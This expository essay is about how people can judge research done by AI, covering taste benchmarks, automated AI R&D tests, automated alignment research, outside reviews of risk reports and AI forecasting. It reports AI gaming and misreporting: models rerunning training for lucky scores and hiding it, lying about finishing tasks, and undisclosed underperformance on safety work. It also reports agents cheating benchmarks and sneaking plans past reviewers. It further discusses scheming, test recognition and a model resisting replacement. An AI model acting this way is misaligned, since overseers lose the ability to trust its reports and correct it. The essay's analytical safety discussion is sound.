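Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an easier way to use hindsight. Anthropic examined sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that didn't help. It gave various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step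 better in 51% of these comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

Anthropic chose the moments because the researcher's decision had been poor, so the 64% figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview usually has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. As Anthropic points out, the researcher's choice is more useful as a fixed standard for comparing models over time, and the models improved by that standard.

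Nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge also had to predict where it would have led, using only a record of what followed the researcher's step. It could probably do this well when the session ended with a clear cause of the crash, since a step towards that cause would have saved time. A suggestion that might have led to a different discovery would be harder to judge. The measurement is better informed than a rating given in advance, but it is still a model's judgment.

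### Whole research projects

Individual decisions can look sensible even when the whole project achieves little. Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables has received data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, and an author of each original paper reviewed the result as a conference submission.

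Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented computers. The reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data and then argued that the kind it was looking for did not exist, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

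On TasteVal, the same Claude model was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference that could be due to chance. A model can therefore be nearly as good as experts at improving a known score and still fail at a project where it must decide what would count as a contribution. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that experimental skill carries over to open-ended research.

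AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review. But it mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might be good enough to use in training, but say this experiment can't establish that, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

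Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways, though more recent models may do better.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that gives a numerical score instead of a review. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a new way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignored how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method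 achieved no real improvement.

The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's mean score. Fable 5 wrote privately that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with better scores. Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report omitted its reruns. Both reports also presented methods based on existing work as if they were new.

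Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite. Their agents reported negative results and gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Epoch AI's models had a number to beat, which may have given them more reason to search for lucky runs, but the studies are too small and too different to establish the cause.

Epoch AI's researchers could see the scores immediately, but to find out what they meant, they had to read the models' private reasoning and compare the models' methods with earlier work. A program could have found some of this out by rerunning each method many times. Deciding whether a method is new is harder, because most inventions build on earlier work and experts have to judge how large a change deserves credit.

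This kind of test also goes out of date quickly. The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledging the source, though its version didn't match the original. To keep measuring invention, evaluators need a steady supply of good unpublished research.

Some research can't be compared by score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. This judgment is expert opinion, but it comes from the people who would have used the tests. Designing tests involves deciding what is worth measuring, an ability that TasteVal leaves out.

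### Choosing the problem

Automatic checks now cover much of experimental design, if someone supplies the problem and a sound measure of success. They are also starting to cover the interpretation of results, at least for predicting whether an improvement will replicate or how large it will be. Choosing a problem, recognising an original contribution and deciding when to abandon a project still depend largely on opinion.

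Cheap AI labour could make some of these choices easier to check. If an agent can carry out a small project for a few hundred dollars, the company can run pilots on both outages and security holes before the research director chooses between them. The director can then judge results rather than ideas, which the experiments by Si and colleagues suggest is more reliable. Pilots are less useful when a project needs an enormous training run or years of data. The director must also still decide how many prevented outages are worth one security hole.

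Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up a great deal even if models never develop good taste. This is its reply to the objection that AI can't drive progress alone while people still choose the problems. It says that most progress in AI is incremental, with ideas that change the whole field arriving years apart, and that models already excel at repeatedly enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic also thinks that taste may be improving like other abilities, and its measurement of next steps gives that view limited support.

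The argument about speed is plausible, but faster work would make the remaining human decisions more important. Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI takes over the other 95%. The researcher could then direct up to 20 times as much work, and a badly chosen problem could waste 20 times as much. If models also write the proposals, researchers will choose among ideas from systems that may have learned what researchers like. The 53% agreement in TASTE suggests researchers would often struggle to tell a persuasive proposal from a good one.

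## Judging alignment research

AI companies want to use models for alignment research as well as for research that makes models more capable. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith explains that this seems pressing because alignment may need a great deal of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few. But if people judge alignment research badly, they may release a dangerous model because an earlier model's research persuaded them that the new one was safe.

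Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people to study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which is a judgment, based on all available evidence, of how likely the new agents are to be safe. If that likelihood is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. The assessment resembles the release memo, but the product is an AI model and a bad decision could do far more harm.

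The danger they focus on is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the plan could fail anyway. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can measure an advanced model's safety only through proxies.
2. They have to combine many uncertain findings into one assessment.
3. Training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers miss them.
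4. Trial and error is unsafe, so later experience may come too late to correct a mistake.

If all four hold, a developer could have a persuasive but wrong assessment of a dangerous model and find the mistake only after deployment. The starting assumption that the AI makes an honest effort may also be too optimistic, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

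### Safety measured through proxies

Alignment researchers can't give a model control of a power grid to find out whether it would misuse that control. Instead, they run honesty tests, examine the model's internal activity or try their techniques on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about situations they can't test. Capabilities researchers have an easier time because they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, and the benchmark measures something close to what they want.

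Alignment benchmarks exist too, but a good score is hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the benchmarks. She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. In a small example of the difficulty, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when a task mentioned a benchmark.

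The premise is weaker for ordinary misbehaviour by current models, because people can see much of it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued in late 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reading a record of their actions, though reviewers sometimes wanted a model's help, only because the records were long. He expects the real difficulty to start when a model's actions become too complex for its overseers to follow, since they will then have no reliable way to find out whether it behaved well. He thinks researchers who can read the model's internal activity might still catch it, because a more capable model can act better during a test but may not be any better at keeping signs of the test out of that activity. This would be a better proxy, though researchers would still have to judge how far to trust it.

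Premise 1 therefore holds for the rare, catastrophic behaviour that a safety assessment is mainly about. There is less support for the claim that people systematically misjudge alignment research, which must be true for it to be hard to supervise in the Institute's sense. The near-random agreement among safety researchers in TASTE shows that they disagree about which proposals are good, but not that they share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues support the claim with cases from the history of science, such as the aether, and with examples of AI errors, but they don't measure how often alignment researchers are wrong in the same direction.

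### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Suppose a developer begins with even odds that a new model is safe. Ten studies then all favour safety, and each one alone would triple the odds. If the studies are independent, the developer can multiply:

3¹⁰ = 59,049

The odds of safety are 59,049 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is below 0.002%. But if all ten rest on one assumption, so that they are right or wrong together, the last nine add nothing to the first, and the odds are 3 to 1, with a 25% chance that the model is unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how a model's behaviour arises from the personas it has learned. Even if no paper contains a mistake, the combined estimate is wrong when someone adds them up as if they were independent.

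Most real cases fall between these extremes. Say that a safe model passes every study and an unsafe one has a one in three chance of passing any single study, so that each pass triples the odds. Let q be the chance that a shared flaw lets an unsafe model pass all of them. After n passes, the odds of safety are

odds = 1 / (q + (1 − q)rⁿ)

Here r is an unsafe model's chance of passing a study when there is no shared flaw. Setting r = (1/3 − q)/(1 − q) ensures that one study alone still triples the odds.

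| Chance of a shared flaw (q) | Odds of safety after 1 study | After 10 studies | After 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 |
| 1% | 3 to 1 | About 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| One third | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The odds can never exceed 1/q, however many studies the agents produce. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw can't get past 10 to 1 by commissioning more work of the same kind. To do better, researchers have to test the assumption or find evidence that doesn't depend on it. Cheap AI labour helps with this only if someone directs it at the right assumption. Almost all of the remaining risk is q, which is somebody's opinion, as with the chemical plant whose equations might omit corrosion.

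Human researchers have this problem too, since they share methods and fashions. It is probably worse for AI agents, because many of them are copies of one model, and a developer may have trained them all against the same reward model. Some connections between papers are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique. Others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't, any two of the three coins are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

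The connections between studies can also change from one generation of models to the next. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time. A developer could reduce the problem by having an agent pick a few key papers, but would then be trusting the agent's choice.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the same structure. It bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour broadly. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained these particular models, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than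 it believes. That would weaken the evidence from tests of the current models and from much of the reassuring experience with earlier ones. The report also contains a review by Claude, which is useful as an extra reader but a poor candidate for independent evidence about Claude.

### Errors that survive review

Premise 3 is about selection. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Eight obvious and 18 subtle errors survive. Now suppose the developer trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, and this reduces each type of error by the percentage that reviewers catch. New drafts then contain eight obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, and about one obvious error and 16 subtle ones remain after review.

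| | Errors left after review | Share that are subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 | 69% |
| After training | 17 | 95% |

After training, reviewers miss a larger share of the agent's errors, as the premise predicts, but there are fewer errors in total. The work gets worse only if the agent learns to replace obvious errors with subtle ones, for instance by hiding a failed experiment instead of fixing it, or if reviewers check less carefully because they see fewer errors. Both are plausible. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to be under pressure to review much more work. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts.

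Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. That mistake is trivial to fix once somebody notices it, but a safety argument that relies on concepts people can't follow would be much harder to correct.

Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research is the fullest account of such errors in practice. He wrote in April 2026, mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and his impression was that models were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well. In one case, he had several agents try to improve a score, then asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach was blatantly cheating. The merging model had detected this and confirmed it as soon as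 he asked, but its summary hadn't clearly flagged the cheating, and Greenblatt had already wasted time having it tune the combined version.

Separate AI reviewers helped, especially when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, but write-ups sometimes persuaded them that a failed project had succeeded. He estimates that prompts and reviews designed for the specific faults solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He thinks the likely cause is training that rewarded apparent success on tasks that are hard to grade, and he doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work.

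This is one user's experience, and it is unusual. Greenblatt gives models very hard tasks and lets them run for long periods, which he says probably makes the problems more common and easier to see. Newer models have replaced the two he used most, and the Opus 4.8 agents that wrote the two rejected papers were open about their negative results.

Greenblatt expected rapid improvement on tasks like his own, adjusted for what newer models can do. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. He thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't help. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix overselling in software work, and they could do so with training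 data that does little for safety research.

In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, someone who works at an AI company accepted that the behaviour was more common than they had thought, but objected to the gloomy tone. They argued that a few years earlier many people had expected models this capable to subvert their training or seek power strategically, and models weren't doing so. They saw the faults Greenblatt described as crude habits, which are easier to detect than a strategy. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but drew less comfort from it. He had put the chance of scheming at this level of ability at only about 2%, so its absence could hardly change his mind.

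The two disagreed about how frightening current models are, but the company employee agreed that models underperform on work that is hard to evaluate and that they weren't yet aligned enough to automate alignment research.

### Learning from mistakes

Science often progresses despite poor individual judgment because later experiments expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but note that this process of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They think alignment can't safely rely on it, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

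Optimists reply that developers have already got alignment wrong many times without disaster, and can learn from their failures as engineers learn to build better bridges after one falls. Recent events give this some support, because the failures were visible and the companies had time to react. Cotra reports that after a wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

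Unlike a collapsed bridge, a failed AI model might try to prevent its own replacement. Premise 4 is false for most failures of current models, because people can withdraw or retrain the models, but it becomes true when a single failure could be irreversible. Nobody knows which generation of models will first be capable of such a failure. Experience gained before then is still valuable if lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones.

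Researchers can also make some mistakes safely by building "model organisms", models they have given a known fault. If a method for detecting misalignment misses the fault, they learn about the method's limits at little risk. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger suggests that the strongest evidence for a future training method may have to come from tests of this kind. These tests give researchers a known answer to check against, which alignment research otherwise lacks. Researchers must still judge whether a planted fault behaves like one that arises by itself.

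### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The best evidence against pessimism about automated alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents tried to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

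The score was based on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 10% of three gaps gives a geometric mean of 34%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%, and the score is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

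For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always appeared in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. When agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so using several different measures seems to matter.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't see results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. More surprisingly,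 starting agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. The agents seemed to need little guidance on how to reach a goal once it was fixed.

A monitor searched all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 attempts, none of which had produced a method they reported. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor recognised, and they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

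In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%, and used only about 2,400 examples. The plan for automated alignment depends on models helping to align more capable ones, and in this test that worked on failures that people had already defined.

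Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks, and warn that the findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Agents can't work on a failure that nobody has noticed, because it has no benchmark, and they would get far fewer attempts at failures that appear only after days of activity. Judge models produced some of the scores, so even this work didn't rely entirely on automatic checks.

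The experiment changes the argument because it shows that agents can now do much of the work of reducing known bad behaviour, which is a large part of what alignment teams do. At least some alignment research can therefore be checked, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their argument concerns the next step, when someone has to decide what success on ten benchmarks implies about a model's behaviour in general. All the tests in the experiment measured behaviour, so a model that had learned to recognise tests might pass every one. The researchers did reject methods that made the Opus checkpoint more aware of being tested, which reduces that risk to the extent that such awareness can be measured.

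### When the problem is supervision itself

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This problem is closer to the centre of the dispute because the weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could measure what share of the possible improvement each method achieved. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% after training on true answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70% achieves half the possible improvement and scores 0.5.

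Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods on a set of chat preferences and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. In the example above, those scores would mean 64.6% and 79.4% correct answers. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, though another of their methods failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

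The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could learn the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score rose. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to find out which were right instead of learning from the weak model, as they were supposed to. After the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight.

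Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. The result could matter beyond its direct use, because a good general solution to weak supervision would also help with problems that have no score. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay was sceptical because the experiment needs someone who knows the right answers. Once models do better research than people, people become the weak supervisor and can no longer tell how well the method has worked.

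Both experiments make alignment research cheaper, but people still choose what to measure, and that choice is also hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents eventually design the measures as well, one subtle flaw in a measure will affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it.

### Outside reviews of a safety assessment

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how well experts can judge an existing overall safety assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently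 ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

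METR has reached similarly mixed verdicts on the danger that AI could automate research and development too quickly. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had extensive access to private data for its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

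These reviewers found gaps in the reasoning, separated the conclusion from the evidence offered for it, and changed their view of the monitoring when they saw more examples. But they couldn't replace the missing evidence. An assessment that depends on what a model is unable to do also gets weaker as models become more capable, so future assessments will have to rely more on evidence about alignment.

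### Starting with the work people can judge

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research describes a more hopeful approach, in which people evaluate the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself. A manager who can't follow a specialist's report may still have good reason to trust the specialist. For an AI model, such reasons could come from its record on questions with known answers, studies of how its training generalises, or evidence about its internal reasoning.

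Most of those studies are empirical, so a developer could automate empirical alignment research first and use the results to decide how far to trust models with conceptual work, which people judge less well. The experiments with automated researchers make that first step look much more practical than it did when he wrote. They also suggest using cheap labour to test the assumptions that many other studies share, a use that the ten-study calculation supports.

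The second step is less certain. A model with an excellent record on empirical questions may still reason badly about conceptual ones, and the proposed methods for breaking hard judgments into easier ones have trouble with correlated evidence. Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives several reasons for people to keep working on its hardest problems themselves. One is that people who have never attempted this research won't know what to ask the models for or be able to give them accurate feedback. Another is that a company in a race may not have time to wait for its automated researchers to work out the answer.

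## Judging strategy and policy advice

Alignment researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether their method finds it. People who judge advice on business strategy or government policy have no known answer to check it against, and they may not know whether the advice was good even years after acting on it.

### Two advisers and one release

Suppose the payment bug will cost the software company £40,000 if it isn't fixed before the sales weekend. Shipping the fix on Friday would prevent that loss but might cause an outage costing £500,000. Two advisers accept these figures but disagree about the risk. Anna puts the chance of an outage at 2%, which makes the expected cost of shipping £10,000, so she recommends it. Ben puts it at 20%, which makes the expected cost £100,000, so he recommends waiting.

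The manager ships the fix and nothing goes wrong. Anna appears to have given the better advice, but if Ben's figure was right, the weekend still had an 80% chance of going well. If the manager thought at first that either figure was equally likely to be right, the probability that Anna's was right is now

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) = 0.55

The manager would have learned more from an outage, which would have raised the probability that Ben was right to 91% but cost £500,000. If every release went well, the manager would need 15 similar releases to be 95% sure of Anna's figure.

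If the manager waits, the company loses the £40,000 that both advisers expected and learns nothing about the risk of shipping on Friday. If Ben is too cautious, a manager who always follows his advice will therefore never find out, because people get evidence only about the options they choose.

A company that makes 500 releases a year could pick some low-risk ones at random, ship them on Fridays and compare the results with the rest. A government deciding whether to join a currency union can't do this, because it will probably decide only once, and recessions and elections will also affect the economy over the following decade.

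### When experience makes judgment trustworthy

A manager can still rely on judgment if experience has made it good. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied people who make good decisions under pressure, such as firefighters. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities, which takes practice and prompt feedback. They also concluded that people's confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign of its accuracy.

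A release manager who makes ten decisions a week and hears about any outage by Monday meets both conditions fairly well, at least for the releases that go ahead. A minister negotiating a treaty meets neither, and long experience doesn't make up for this if the minister rarely learns which decisions were mistakes.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well experts forecast in such conditions. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that the experts did little better than chance on average and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts the media often consulted tended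 to be less accurate than the others.

The last finding resembles rater exploitation. Editors and producers chose experts without checking their accuracy, and the experts they favoured were more confident than their records justified. Training a language model on readers' approval of political advice would create a similar incentive for overconfidence.

However, Tetlock tested the experts' own forecasts, and judging someone else's advice may be easier than producing it. His later forecasting tournaments identified "superforecasters", people who predict political and economic events consistently well. A measured record is therefore a better reason to trust an adviser than reputation. Subject knowledge may add less to forecasting accuracy than one would expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters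 and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions about topics such as AI, climate change and nuclear war.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is the best case for checking strategic advice automatically, because a program can score a forecast once the event has happened or failed to happen. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

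where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best average score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average, while a forecast of either 90% or 50% will score 0.25, which is worse.

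A single score can still mislead. After the successful weekend, Anna's forecast scores 0.0004, which looks far better than Ben's 0.04. But if the company ships 100 similar releases and 20 cause outages, Anna averages 0.192 and Ben a better 0.160. With enough forecasts, the Brier score can separate good judgment from luck.

### Training on questions that have resolved

The Brier score can also be a verifiable reward. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the results. The model made forecasts for each event on several dates, each time searching an archive of news available by then and giving a probability for every possible outcome. A program scored each forecast against what happened, and no person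 graded the reasoning.

The trained model gave the highest probability to the correct outcome for 50.5% of 230 later events, up from 41.6%. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than scores on yes-or-no questions. Assigning equal probabilities to all outcomes would have scored 0.771.

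Ye and colleagues also gave other models the articles that the trained model had found. Those models' forecasts improved slightly, by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained model had become somewhat better at finding evidence. It had improved more at turning evidence into probabilities, scoring about 0.06 better than the untrained model when both read the same articles.

The training algorithm can spoil an honest score. Group relative policy optimisation divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Small differences between the forecasts change the Brier score four times as much if the event fails to happen as if it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so cases where the event happens get four times the weight they should. The training then pulls the forecasts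 towards

(0.8 × 4) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.94

Ye and colleagues left out the division because, in their experiments, it made forecasts too extreme while barely changing how often the top choice was right. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, and a minister would have received overconfident advice from a model trained entirely on real outcomes.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes another side effect of scoring, in a model trained on about 50,000 questions generated from news. A Brier score alone gave the model little reason to attempt hard questions, where its confidence was low. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

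Developers can avoid the long wait for results by using old questions, as Ye and colleagues did, or by choosing new ones that resolve quickly. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports that agents improved during eight consecutive days of training on live questions. But neither method provides many examples of decisions whose effects take 20 years to appear.

### AI systems and expert forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower scores are better). By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI,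 xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for evidence and combines several models' forecasts, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human baseline is frozen. The objection is fair, but a contest in which humans and bots answered the same new questions gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals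 had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Another weakness of ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the entrants had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. Neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters had shown they could improve on the market price, so equal scores on these questions are weaker evidence of insight than they seem.

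Forecasters also do badly when the environment changes quickly, as Kahneman and Klein's first condition would suggest. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

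### What forecasts leave out

To choose between shipping and waiting, the manager needs two conditional forecasts: the chance of an outage if the company ships on Friday and the chance if it waits. Only the forecast for the option the company chooses can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander's article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

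Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the manager's question. Suppose simple releases have a 2% chance of causing an outage and complex ones 20%, and managers ship only the simple ones on Fridays. The company's records will show outages after 2% of Friday releases. Anna's estimate may come from these records, and it would be a good forecast for the releases managers usually ship. But if this fix is complex, Ben is right. In Alexander's political example, a party may be more likely to win an election when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that its policies caused it.

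Forecasters can reduce this problem by taking more circumstances into account. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. This helps only with circumstances that someone has thought of and measured. To test causal forecasts directly, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Researchers can then see the outcomes of both decisions, which is impossible with real history, but success at Freeciv may not carry over to real governments.

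Warnings are also hard to score when they prevent the event they predict. If an analyst gives a bank an 80% chance of failing and regulators rescue it because of her forecast, a program that scores only what happened would give her a poor Brier score of 0.64, even though her warning helped save the bank.

Long-term questions are even harder to judge. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about long-term dangers to humanity, but by mid-2025 researchers could score only its near-term questions. Forecasters' equal accuracy on those questions can't settle their disagreements about the end of the century.

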